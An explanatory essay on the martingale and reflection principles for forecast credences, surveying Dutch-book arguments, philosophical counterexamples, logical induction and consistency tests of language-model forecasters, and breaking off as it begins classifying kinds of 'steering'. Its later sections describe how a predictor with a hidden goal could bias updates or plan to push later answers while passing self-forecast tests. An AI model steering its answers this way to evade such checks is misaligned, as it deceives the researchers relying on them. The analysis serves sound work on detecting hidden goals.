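# Martingale and reflection tests on a predictor's expected future beliefs

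## What it means for a forecast to equal its expected future value

A predictor that handles evidence properly cannot expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 30% today but expects Friday's updated forecast to average 40%, the forecaster already has a reason to say 40% and has not used it. Philosophers call this rule the reflection principle, while statisticians and economists call it the martingale property. Since 2024, machine-learning researchers have also used it to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

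The arithmetic is short. Suppose a predictor gives some claim A a probability of 0.30. A piece of evidence E will either turn up tomorrow or fail to, and the predictor gives E a probability of 0.4. It gives A a probability of 0.6 on the supposition that E turns up and 0.1 on the supposition that it doesn't. The weighted average is

$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30,$$

which matches today's figure. Now suppose that tomorrow comes and the predictor actually gives A a probability of 0.7 if E has turned up, and 0.2 if it hasn't. The average becomes

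$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40.$$

Today's forecast of 0.30 is now 0.10 below the expected value of tomorrow's forecast. This inconsistency is between the two days' forecasts, so checking either day's probabilities alone would not reveal it. Tomorrow, the predictor will give A 0.7 and not-A 0.3 if E occurs, or A 0.2 and not-A 0.8 if it doesn't. Both pairs add up to one, as do today's probabilities.

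### Credence and static coherence

A credence is the probability that a predictor assigns to a claim at a given time. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti treated credences as prices. Weiss (2026) does the same in *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, a dissertation that rebuilds ordinary probability theory before turning to physics. There, P(A) is the price at which a gambler would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. For a language model, the credence is the probability that the model states, or one that a researcher reads from its outputs. The tests in this field need only that number, and whether it reflects a belief in any deeper sense is a separate question, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

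A predictor's credences are statically coherent if those it holds in one state of information together obey the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar define this precisely in terms of the finest outcomes $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$ that a list of questions can tell apart. The credences $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ are coherent if there are non-negative weights $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, adding up to one, such that each $p_i$ equals the total weight of the outcomes in which $E_i$ happens.

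De Finetti proved that credences fail this condition exactly when they permit a Dutch book, a set of bets at the predictor's own prices that loses it money whatever happens. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges and sells one on the full range gains about 0.033 however the stock moves.

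Coherence is a weak demand, though. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent, and will be wrong about nearly everything. Coherence also depends on which questions are asked. Adding events to the list can increase the incoherence found but never reduce it. Even a very long list, however, would not expose the predictor with the 0.7 and the 0.2 if every question is asked at the same moment.

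### Deriving the martingale property

Write $P_0$ for the predictor's credences now and $P_1$ for its credences after the next evidence. The conditional probability of A given E is

$$P_0(A \mid E) = \frac{P_0(A \text{ and } E)}{P_0(E)}.$$

The conditional credence $P_0(A \mid E)$ is the predictor's current credence in A on the supposition that E is true. A predictor that follows the policy of conditioning adopts this number as its new credence in A when it learns E and nothing more, so that $P_1(A) = P_0(A \mid E)$.

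Let $E_1, \dots, E_n$ be the possible pieces of evidence, exactly one of which will turn out true. If A is true, then it is true together with exactly one of the $E_i$, so

$$P_0(A) = \sum_i P_0(A \text{ and } E_i) = \sum_i P_0(E_i)\, P_0(A \mid E_i).$$

This is the law of total probability. It holds for any coherent credences and has nothing to do with time, since every term in it carries the subscript 0. Time comes in with conditioning. If the predictor will condition, then $P_0(A \mid E_i)$ is also the credence it will have after learning $E_i$, and the right-hand side becomes the expected value of tomorrow's credence:

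$$P_0(A) = \mathbb{E}_0[P_1(A)].$$

This is the martingale property. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is always its present value, like a player's winnings in a fair game. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) cites earlier statements of the rule for beliefs from several literatures, and refers to de Finetti for the comparison with a fair game. If today's credence equals the expected value of tomorrow's, and tomorrow's will equal the expected value of the next day's, then today's also equals the expected value of the credence two days from now. The same reasoning extends to any number of days.

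A credence that follows this rule can still move, and the direction of the move can be partly predictable. In the example, the credence is certain to change, rising by 0.30 with probability 0.4 or falling by 0.20 with probability 0.6. A fall is more likely, but the expected change is zero, because $0.4 \times 0.30 - 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0$. Similarly, a credence of 0.95 will usually rise slightly and occasionally fall sharply. People often describe the rule loosely, as saying that nobody can guess the direction of the change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) does this too, but its formula states the rule precisely: for every prior credence $p$, the expected change $\mathbb{E}[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p]$ is zero.

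The reflection principle goes back to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who proposed it in 1984. It concerns the predictor's credences about its own future credences:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = q) = q.$$

On the supposition that tomorrow's credence in A will be 0.7, today's conditional credence in A should be 0.7. The martingale property follows by another use of the law of total probability, this time over the possible future credences $q_i$ instead of the possible evidence:

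$$P_0(A) = \sum_i q_i \, P_0(P_1(A) = q_i).$$

Weiss derives the formula this way. Spohn (2023) calls it the iteration principle and describes a prior opinion as a weighted mixture of the opinions the person might come to hold. Spohn's standard case is conditioning on one of several possible pieces of evidence, but the principle also covers experiences that shift the probabilities of the evidence without making any of it certain. The principle has exceptions, since nobody should defer to a future self who will be drugged or forgetful.

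Some writers, including Dorst in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, treat "martingale" and "reflection" as two names for one rule. Dorst applies the rule to politics, arguing that people sort themselves into like-minded networks and can often predict how their opinions will develop, which a standard Bayesian could not do. For a single claim, however, the two rules differ. If the example's predictor moves to 0.45 after E and to 0.20 otherwise, its average future credence is $0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30$, so the martingale property holds. But today's credence in A, supposing that tomorrow's will be 0.45, is 0.6, because a credence of 0.45 tomorrow would mean that E had occurred. Reflection therefore fails, and so does conditioning. The predictor underreacts to both kinds of news, but the two errors cancel in the average, so a predictor can satisfy the martingale property and still update badly.

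### When the identity tests updating

The derivation also assumes that the forecaster updates by conditioning, which coherence alone does not require. Weiss states that, without further assumptions, no coherence argument compels a gambler who learns $E$ to adopt $P_0(A \mid E)$. So a researcher can check what looks like the same equation in two largely unrelated ways.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, include the equation among ten checks on language models. They write $\mathbb{F}$ for the model's forecast, and their ExpEvidence check requires

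$$\mathbb{F}(P) = \mathbb{F}(P \mid Q)\,\mathbb{F}(Q) + \mathbb{F}(P \mid \neg Q)\,(1 - \mathbb{F}(Q)).$$

Paleka and colleagues put each question to the model separately and with the same information, without telling it that Q has happened. They therefore call their whole set of checks static. Even this check was hard for models of that time. OpenAI's o1-mini exceeded the violation threshold on 47% of the ExpEvidence question sets, which they built from forecasting platforms. But a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the check.

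The predictor from the opening example also passes, because its answers today (0.30, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1) fit the equation exactly. To test how it updates, a researcher has to tell it that E has happened, or that E has not, and substitute its new credence for the corresponding conditional probability. Then 0.6 becomes 0.7, 0.1 becomes 0.2, and the equation fails by 0.10.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes synchronic Dutch books, whose bets a person would accept all at once, from diachronic ones, whose bets come at different times. No synchronic book exists against the example's predictor on either day, but a bettor who knows how the predictor will revise its forecast can make a diachronic one. Today the bettor buys a ticket from the predictor for $0.30 that pays $1 if A happens, and sells the predictor a ticket for $0.20 that pays $0.50 if E happens.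 Tomorrow the bettor sells the A ticket back. If E has happened, the bettor receives $0.70 for it and pays $0.50 on the E ticket. If E has not happened, the bettor receives $0.20 and pays nothing. Either way the bettor makes $0.10, which equals the gap between the predictor's forecast today and the average forecast it expects to give tomorrow.

The credences 0.7 and 0.2 are what conditioning would produce in a predictor that had started with 0.4 for A and 0.4 for E. So the example's predictor behaves as if it had swapped one prior for another when the evidence arrived. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows more generally that a predictor's estimates form a martingale under its own probabilities for the data if it applies Bayes' rule throughout to one fixed prior. If the prior changes with the amount of data, the predictor can be Bayesian at every step and still have no single probability law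 under which the sequence is a martingale.

For a person, supposing E today and learning E tomorrow are plainly different events, but a language model with fixed weights does both by answering a prompt. The only difference may be whether the prompt presents E as a supposition or as news. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the related worry that it is unclear what counts as evidence for a language model, since it lacks perception, and so norms about updating on evidence do not yet apply to it. Experimenters mostly stipulate that evidence is whatever text enters the model's context, and that the later credence is the answer the model gives with that text in place.

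That seems good enough for a test, but Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt can raise static incoherence by an order of magnitude. Some of the gap between a "suppose E" answer and an "E has happened" answer may therefore come from the wording alone. A researcher needs to know how much uninformative text moves a model's credence before reading much into the effect of informative text.

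### Four ways to take the average

Calculating the credence a predictor should expect to have tomorrow requires probabilities for what will happen tomorrow. These probabilities can come from at least four sources.

In a branching test, the researcher asks the model for its probability of each possible piece of evidence, gives each piece to a different copy of the model, and averages the copies' new credences, weighted by those probabilities. The calculation that produced 0.40 was a branching test. This kind of test assumes that the list of possible evidence is complete, and that a copy responds to evidence in an experiment as the model would outside it.

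A self-forecast test skips the list and asks the model directly what credence it will give later. If the example's predictor answers 0.40 while still giving A 0.30, its answers violate the martingale property. If it answers 0.30 and then moves to 0.7 or 0.2, the two present numbers agree but the forecast of its own behaviour is wrong, which a researcher can discover only by checking its later credences. The test assumes that the model can predict its own answers and reports the prediction honestly.

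Recorded-sequence tests use real-world frequencies. A researcher collects credences that people, markets or models updated as real evidence arrived, and looks for systematic patterns across many questions. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built such a test on a consequence of Bayesian updating. Movement is the squared change in a credence $p$, and uncertainty is $p(1-p)$. In the well-behaved version of the example, expected movement is $0.4 \times 0.30^2 + 0.6 \times 0.20^2 = 0.06$. Uncertainty starts at $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ and falls to an average of $0.4 \times 0.24 + 0.6 \times 0.09 = 0.15$, also a change of 0.06. Excess movement, which is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty, is zero on average for a Bayesian whose prior is correct. Recorded-sequence tests therefore assume that the predictor's prior probabilities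 match the frequencies with which events happen.

Finally, the model can generate the future data itself. In a self-generated-data test, the model samples further observations, the researcher feeds them back in, and the average of the model's new predictions should equal its original prediction. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran an early version of this test on language models. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property over the sequence of answers that a model generates to a question. It also gives an equivalent condition, which is that the model's distribution for a future answer, conditional on the answers so far, is the same however far ahead that answer lies. Self-generated-data tests assume that a model's samples represent what it expects to observe, and that it treats its own output as it would treat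 outside data.

A branching test and a recorded-sequence test can disagree about the same predictor. Suppose a predictor conditions perfectly, moving to 0.6 after E and to 0.1 otherwise, and gives E a probability of 0.4, but E actually occurs in 70% of such cases. The branching test uses the predictor's own 0.4, so its expected future credence is $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.30$, which matches its current credence, and it passes. In the record, its credence rises to an average of $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$, and a recorded-sequence test on enough such cases will find the drift. The drift comes from the predictor's poor estimate of how common E is, not from how it updates.

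A badly behaved predictor can also produce a record without drift. If E occurs in only 20% of cases, the predictor that moves to 0.7 when E occurs and 0.2 when it doesn't has an average later credence of $0.14 + 0.16 = 0.30$, so its recorded credences show no drift. A record can therefore drift because the predictor didn't know how often E occurs, or fail to drift by luck. A branching test avoids both problems because it uses the predictor's own probabilities, but for the same reason it cannot check whether those probabilities are accurate.

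### Goals that act between answers

This matters most for a system whose only job is to predict. Some plans for safe AI, such as the Scientist AI proposal, depend on such a system having no aims of its own that could bias its answers. Training could still leave the system with a tendency to move some credence closer to a wanted value. Here, steering means moving a credence in this way, whether through reports, updates, choices of evidence or actions.

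A static check will catch clumsy steering, where the system inflates its probability for A without changing its probability for not-A. Steering through updates is harder to catch. The system gives slightly too much weight to news that favours A and slightly too little to news against it, but each answer is coherent and defensible on its own. He et al. met the same difficulty when studying language models that cling to their first opinions, because a justified update and a biased one are hard to tell apart in any single example.

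In the opening example, someone who sees only the 0.7 after E can't call it wrong, because E might really be that strong evidence. The error shows only when the 0.7 is checked against the 0.2, the 0.4 for E and the original 0.30, because the four numbers cannot all be right. They don't show where the extra 0.10 came from. It could have come from a goal, or from a habit of treating any news about A as evidence for A.

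## When a rational predictor must trust its future beliefs, and when it need not

A gap between a predictor's credence today and the expected value of its credence tomorrow can be rational, depending on what the predictor expects to happen in between. The gap is a mistake for someone who expects only to read the news, but it may be justified for someone who expects to be drunk. Philosophers have argued for forty years about when such gaps are justified, and the answer affects what a researcher can conclude from a failed test.

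### The bets behind the principle

The statistician Michael Goldstein published an early version of the rule in *The Prevision of a Prevision* (1983). "Prevision" is de Finetti's word for the price that a person considers fair for an uncertain quantity $X$, such as a payment of one dollar for each millimetre of rain on Saturday. Goldstein argued that a person's prevision for $X$ today should equal today's prevision for whatever the later prevision will be:

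$$P_0(X) = P_0(P_1(X)).$$

If $X$ is 1 when A is true and 0 when it is false, this is the martingale property for A.

A year later van Fraassen proposed the stronger, conditional rule in "Belief and the Will" and defended it first by an analogy with promising. People who say "I promise to pay you, but I probably won't" undercut their promise, and van Fraassen thought that people who say "tomorrow I'll be sure of A, but A will probably be false" undercut their standing as believers in much the same way. He also constructed a Dutch book over time, modelled on the philosopher David Lewis's argument for conditioning. According to Michael Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Lewis proved that anyone who updates by a rule other than conditioning is open to a Dutch book in certain natural learning situations. Paul Teller publicized the proof in 1973, but Lewis's own version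 wasn't published until 1999.

Van Fraassen's Dutch book works even against a predictor that satisfies the martingale property. For example, a predictor that underreacts to news might move its credence in A from 0.30 to 0.45 if E occurs, which has probability 0.4, and to 0.20 if it doesn't. If its credence in A today, conditional on tomorrow's credence being 0.45, is 0.6, a bettor can exploit the difference between 0.6 and 0.45.

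Today the bettor sells the predictor a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if A is true, and promises a full refund if tomorrow's credence isn't 0.45. They also make a side bet in which the bettor pays the predictor $0.09 if tomorrow's credence is 0.45 and collects $0.06 if it isn't. The predictor considers this side bet fair, since $0.4 \times 0.09 = 0.6 \times 0.06$. Tomorrow, if the credence is 0.45, the bettor buys the ticket back for $0.45.

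| What happens | Refundable ticket | Side bet | Tomorrow's purchase | Bettor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence moves to 0.45, A is true | −$0.40 | −$0.09 | +$0.55 | +$0.06 |
| Credence moves to 0.45, A is false | +$0.60 | −$0.09 | −$0.45 | +$0.06 |
| Credence moves to 0.20 | $0 | +$0.06 | $0 | +$0.06 |

The predictor accepts every bet at its own prices and loses six cents in every outcome. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) gives the general formula for the sure profit, $d\,|r - n|$, where $r$ is the later credence, $d$ is today's credence that the later credence will be $r$, and $n$ is today's credence in A on that supposition. Here the profit is $0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.06$.

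The Dutch book depends on the predictor knowing how it will update. If the predictor wrongly believed that it would condition, it would give no credence to arriving at 0.45, and its present credences could satisfy reflection. Only a bettor who knew better than the predictor how it would update could then be sure of making money. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher raised another objection, that a sensible agent would foresee the later bet and refuse the early ones. Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's 1993 reply to them compelling.

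### Drugs, dinners and Shangri-La

The more damaging objections came from cases in which following the principle looks silly. In one such case, from 1991, David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you become certain that you will have taken LSQ by this evening, and that your credence in "I can fly" will then be 0.99, reflection requires a credence of 0.99 now, even though taking LSQ is no evidence that anyone can fly.

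William Talbott's example from the same year involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten. Your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.10. Reflection would require you to adopt that credence now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

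In Maher's example, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so eloquent that you will become certain of whatever he reports. If he says heads, the chance is 90% that he knows, 5% that he guessed right and 5% that he guessed wrong. Your credence today in heads, given that report, should therefore be 0.95, but reflection requires it to be 1, the credence you will have after he speaks. In *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), Maher concluded that rationality does not require reflection.

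In all three cases the later self is drugged, forgetful or gullible. Frank Arntzenius's Shangri-La case, published in 2003, is harder to blame on a defect in the later self. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with false memories of the mountains when you arrive; otherwise they will leave your memory alone. The coin lands heads, and you walk through the mountains, certain of where you are. When you reach the city your memories are accurate, but you would have the same memories if you had come by the sea. It therefore seems reasonable for your credence in the mountain route to drop to 1/2, and you can foresee this drop while you are still in the mountains.

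The credence is 1/2 before the toss, 1 or 0 on the road, and 1/2 again in the city. The violation occurs only on the second leg, and a researcher who compared only the first and last credences would miss it because the expected rise and the expected fall cancel.

Philosophers disagree about what the traveller should think on arrival. Wolfgang Schwarz, in a talk titled *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, asks whether people should fit their beliefs only to the evidence they have now or also to evidence they used to have. If the earlier evidence still counts, the traveller should stay certain, and reflection holds. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, dispute Arntzenius's claim to have found limits to conditioning and reflection. A LessWrong post, *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, discusses Arntzenius's five puzzles, including Sleeping Beauty and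 a case of duplication, and argues that none of them requires departing from conditioning.

Spohn accepts that forgetting is a real exception and adds a second principle, that someone who knew more in the past than they do now should defer to their earlier beliefs. A traveller in Shangri-La who finds a diary entry reading "certain that I am in the mountains", and knows it is genuine, should defer to it. The general idea is to defer to whichever self knows more, which is usually the later one.

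### What the losing bets prove

If reflection has exceptions, the Dutch book argument for it, which seems to allow none, must be flawed. This also matters for conditioning, because the case for it rests on a Dutch book argument of the same form.

Christensen responded by giving up on both. Christensen argued that losing money to bets made at different times shows only that a person's earlier and later beliefs disagree, which is no worse than two people disagreeing. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because people use their beliefs to plan, and planning is hopeless if their future opinions need bear no more relation to their present ones than a stranger's would.

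Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt, which is suspecting oneself of incoherence. Suppose you are certain you can't fly, and think there is a 50% chance that someone has spiked your drink with LSQ. A bettor offers you a side bet in which you win $0.495 if the drink is spiked and lose $0.495 if it isn't. If it is spiked, the bettor sells you a ticket this evening for $0.99 that pays $1 if you can fly. You lose $0.495 either way.

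Suppose the drink is clean. The only bet you have made is the side bet, and there is nothing wrong with it, since you would have won it if the drink had been spiked. Your loss is guaranteed only if we add a purchase that you would have made in a different state of mind. Briggs's test is whether the bets that a person's actual credences support would lose in every possible situation, including those in which the person would have bet differently. The book against someone who violates conditioning passes this test, provided that the person can't mistake the evidence, so it shows real incoherence. The book against someone who violates reflection fails the test, so it shows only self-doubt, which a person who may have been drugged ought to have.

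Anna Mahtani reaches a similar conclusion about reflection with a different argument in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*. On Mahtani's definition, people are incoherent if they would consider fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch books for the probability axioms meet this standard, but the one for reflection doesn't. Mahtani leaves open whether the one for conditioning does, so Briggs's defence of conditioning doesn't settle the matter.

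### The repaired principle

Briggs's replacement, Qualified Reflection, requires the predictor to be certain that it will condition on what it learns and that what it learns will be true. Briggs also assumes that the predictor knows its present credences, that it is sure conditioning is the right way to update, and that its possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will arrive. Given these assumptions, $P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r$ follows from the laws of probability, without a betting argument. Jonathan Weisberg had proved a very similar result in 2007, which requires the predictor to be certain that it will still know its own credences later.

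The partition assumption may look like a technicality, but it is easy to break by accident. Suppose that a predictor conditions correctly on E, moving from 0.30 to 0.6, but hears nothing at all if E is false and doesn't treat the silence as news. It then stays at 0.30. Its expected credence tomorrow is

$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.42,$$

well above 0.30, even though it has conditioned correctly on every message it received. Its mistake was to treat the absence of a message as the absence of evidence.

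The role of self-knowledge is still disputed. Rescorla has studied how far the link between reflection, conditioning and Dutch books holds when agents know their own minds imperfectly, and *Reflection and conditionalization* (van Fraassen, 2023) comments on that work.

Not every expected lapse leads to a violation. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described a character called Rational Joe, who expects to misjudge evidence sometimes but has no idea in which direction. Joe's expected overestimates cancel the expected underestimates, so Joe still obeys reflection. Briggs calls this a lucky coincidence, since it rests on Joe's ignorance about the errors and not on any confidence in avoiding them. For everyone else Briggs offers a correction:

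$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r - D_r.$$

$D_r$ is how far the predictor expects a later credence of $r$ to exceed what its evidence then would support. For Persi's friend, $D_1$ is 0.05, so the correct credence is $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$. For someone certain to take LSQ, $D_{0.99}$ is 0.99 minus today's credence in flying, so subtracting it from 0.99 leaves today's credence unchanged.

Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, separates three rules that often share the name. The weakest says that today's credence must lie somewhere in the range of the credences that the predictor might later have, which is how van Fraassen (1995) restated the idea in reply to critics. The other two are the martingale property and the conditional principle. The opening example's predictor, which moves from 0.30 to 0.7 or 0.2, satisfies the range rule and breaks the other two. The underreacting predictor breaks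 only the conditional principle. Someone certain to take LSQ breaks all three, because the only possible later credence is 0.99. (Huttegger uses "martingale property" for the conditional principle, which makes sense if the sequence ends with the truth about A, counted as 1 or 0. The later credence must then equal the expected truth value given that credence.)

Huttegger also gives an argument for all three rules that doesn't involve betting. Suppose the aim is for a predictor's later credence to be as close to the truth as possible, with error measured as the squared difference between that credence and 1 if A is true, or 0 if A is false. By the example predictor's own present credences, moving to 0.6 or 0.1, as conditioning requires, has an expected squared error of 0.15. Moving to 0.7 or 0.2, which violates the martingale property, has an expected error of 0.16. Underreacting by moving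 to 0.45 or 0.20, which satisfies the property, has an expected error of 0.165. Conditioning has the lowest expected error, as it always does by this measure. But the underreacting predictor does slightly worse than the one that violates the martingale property, so the size of a martingale violation is a poor guide to how badly a predictor updates.

Conversely, *Superconditioning* (2024) builds on work by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell to show that a shift from one prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditioning in some larger space exactly when it satisfies a generalized form of reflection. This condition permits many shifts. An observer who sees only that a credence of 0.30 becomes 0.7 or 0.2 can describe the change as conditioning on some unknown signal with probability 0.2. Only the predictor's own probability of 0.4 for E rules this description out.

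### An honest predictor that expects its own corruption

The repaired principle has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to use reflection to look for hidden goals. Suppose that a forecasting model gives A a credence of 0.30. It learns that there is a 50% chance that someone will retrain it next week on doctored data, after which it will answer 0.90 whatever the truth. Otherwise nothing will change. Its expected later credence is

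$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.60.$$

If a researcher asks an honest model for its present credence and the credence it expects to have later, it will answer 0.30 and 0.60. These answers fail the self-forecast test by a wide margin, even though the model has done nothing wrong. To pass, it would have to raise its present forecast to 0.60 because of data it knows to be doctored, or misreport what it expects. A model that secretly plans to push its later answers toward 0.90 can pass by answering 0.30 to both questions.

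Retraining doesn't always justify a gap between a model's current credence and the credence it expects to have later. Briggs discusses an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at a university and expects that immersion there will probably turn a student into a believer. The agnostic has no reason to move toward belief now if the university simply corrupts people's standards of evidence, but reflection applies in full if it teaches students to notice good evidence they had been missing. A model that expects retraining on accurate new data is in the second position, so it should not expect its credence in A to go up or down on average.

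The principle also holds for Luc Bovens's small-town scientist, against many people's intuitions. The scientist has what looks like strong evidence for a discovery, but knows that most scientists in similar positions come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs says the scientist should lower their credence somewhat now, before the contrary evidence arrives, if they expect the later doubts to be a sound response to true and representative evidence.

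Averaging Briggs's correction over all the possible later credences gives a simple reading of what a self-forecast test measures:

$$\mathbb{E}_0[P_1(A)] - P_0(A) = \mathbb{E}_0[D].$$

The gap is the net amount by which the predictor expects its later credences to depart from its evidence. This could result from doctored data, forgetting, a bad habit the predictor knows about, or an intention to behave differently later, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

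Branching tests on a language model avoid some of the reasons a rational predictor might distrust its future beliefs. Each copy has the same weights and keeps the original prompt, so there is no drug and normally no forgetting between the two answers. A failure is therefore harder to excuse, and the remaining excuses mostly concern evidence. A copy might overlook that being told nothing is informative, or it might doubt what the researcher tells it. If it suspects that the researcher invented $E$, it can reasonably stop short of $P_0(A \mid E)$.

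### Changing one's mind by thinking

Everything so far assumes that credences change because evidence arrives. But people also change their minds by working something out, and so do language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the ten-thousandth decimal digit of the square root of 2 would sensibly give a credence of 0.5 that it is even. But that claim is mathematically true or false, so the laws of probability, strictly applied, require a credence of 1 or 0 from the start. A perfectly coherent predictor therefore never learns anything by thinking, and the martingale property holds trivially across its reasoning steps.

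In 1990, Skyrms proposed extending the rule with an idea called black-box learning. The predictor doesn't specify what it will learn, or even whether it will learn anything it could put into words. It considers only what its later credence in A might be. Huttegger lists "just going to think about some topic" among the situations covered. Reflection is then a condition for treating the later credence as an improvement. If $P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r$, the predictor regards whatever happens in the black box as a source of information about A.

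This describes what it means for a reasoner to trust its own thinking, but it doesn't show that a real reasoner, with limited time and an imperfect grasp of logic, could have credences that meet the condition. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took up that problem in *Logical Induction* (2016).

Garrabrant and colleagues model a reasoner as a market. On each day $n$ the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a mathematical language, and $P_n(\varphi)$ is the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence $\varphi$ is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the market's prices, and each must decide its trades on day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A trader's possible gains and losses are those it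 would have under any assignment of truth values that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market that no such trader can exploit a logical inductor, and they constructed an algorithm that produces one.

This standard is weaker than immunity to Dutch books. A trader may take money from the market, even a lot, as long as its winnings don't grow without limit while its risk stays bounded. Because the standard is weaker, a reasoner can meet it even if it hasn't yet worked out all the consequences of what it knows.

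### What logical induction proves about future beliefs

A logical inductor can assign prices to claims about its own later prices, because those prices are the output of a computation and a mathematical language can describe computations. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result that they call "no expected net update". Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, and let $f(n)$ be some later day, such as $n + 1$ or $n^2$. Then

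$$P_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n[P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The gap between today's price and today's expectation of the later price shrinks toward zero. This is the martingale property for a reasoner whose credences can change through calculation alone.

A simple trade shows why the gap has to shrink. Suppose the market's price for a sentence is 0.30 today, but its expectation of the later price is 0.40. A trader can buy the sentence for $0.30 and sell, for $0.40, a promise to pay the later price. Later, the trader sells the sentence at that price and hands over the proceeds, keeping $0.10 whatever the price is. One such opportunity doesn't affect the market's status, but if gaps of this size recurred forever, the profits would grow without limit.

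The counterpart of van Fraassen's principle is a theorem that the paper calls self-trust. Roughly, on the supposition that its later credence in $\varphi$ will be above $p$, a logical inductor's present credence is at least about $p$. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n) \cdot I_n\big] \gtrsim p_n \, \mathbb{E}_n[I_n],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if not, $\gtrsim$ allows a shortfall that vanishes as $n$ grows, and $I_n$ is a blurred version of "the later price is above $p_n$". Instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the threshold, $I_n$ climbs steeply but continuously just above it.

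The blurring is necessary because, without it, sentences that refer to their own prices produce a contradiction. One such sentence is "On day $m$, the price of this sentence will be below 0.5." If its price on day $m$ is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the right credence conditional on that price is 0, but reflection would require at least 0.5. A reasoner that can describe its own future credences and work out what this sentence implies therefore can't satisfy the exact principle for every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that as $m$ grows, the day-$m$ prices of such sentences converge to the threshold, so close to it that the market can't reliably predict which side they will fall on.

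These guarantees hold only in the limit, and the paper gives no useful bound on how long convergence takes. It also proves that a logical inductor remains one even if you change its prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days. All of a market's first billion prices could therefore be skewed toward some target, and the market could still meet the criterion. So no finite experiment can show that a reasoner violates the criterion, and satisfying it guarantees nothing about any particular answer. The known algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody has shown that a language model approximates a logical inductor.

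The no-expected-net-update result is also about the reasoner's own expectations, so it is a counterpart of the self-forecast test. The paper has separate theorems about what actually happens. If the reasoner learns the answers to earlier questions in a sequence soon enough, the average difference between its probabilities and the truth tends to zero. Without that feedback, the guarantee is weaker.

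It seems fair to hold a chain of reasoning to the martingale property only once the reasoner has had feedback on similar questions. Imagine a quiz in which 80% of the arithmetic claims are false but most of them look true. A solver starts each question at a credence of about 0.7 and, after working through it, ends up on average at about 0.2. On the first few questions this drift is no fault of the solver, who had no way of knowing how the quiz was designed. But a solver who has seen the answers to forty-nine questions and still starts the fiftieth at 0.7 is ignoring an obvious pattern. In a logical inductor's market, a very simple trader would make large profits by betting against those starting credences.

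Predictable movement during reasoning seems to be a fault when the pattern is easy to detect and the reasoner has had the chance to learn it. If detecting the pattern would take as much work as the reasoning itself, there is nothing to correct. A language model with fixed weights does not carry lessons from one separate conversation to the next, so any chance it had to learn the pattern came mostly in training. Researchers who apply the rule to chains of reasoning, as He and colleagues do, have to assume that training was enough.

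## Which kinds of steering break the rule and which pass

Suppose a predictor gives A a credence of 0.30 and is steering that credence toward 0.9. It can distort its response to news, respond correctly but interfere with which news arrives, or interfere with A itself. Some of these methods shift the average of its later credences and others leave it unchanged, so the branching and self-forecast tests detect only some steering.

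### A pull in the update rule

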